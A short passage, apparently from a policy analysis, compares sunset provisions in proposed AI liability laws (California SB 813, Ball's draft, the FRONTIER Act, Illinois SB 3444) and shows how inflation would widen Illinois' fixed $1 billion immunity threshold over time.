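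The three-year limits in California's SB 813, Ball's draft and the June version of the FRONTIER Act apply only to certifiers' licenses or to the override of state laws, so they would not end any protection from victims' lawsuits.

Illinois' SB 3444 comes closest to a conditional sunset clause because it would stop applying if federal requirements overlapped with its own, but courts might have to decide how much overlap is enough. Inflation would also broaden its immunity, which begins at thresholds such as $1 billion of property damage. If that threshold stayed fixed from 2027 and prices rose 3 percent a year, by 2057 the immunity would cover accidents that caused as little as $412 million of damage in 2027 dollars.
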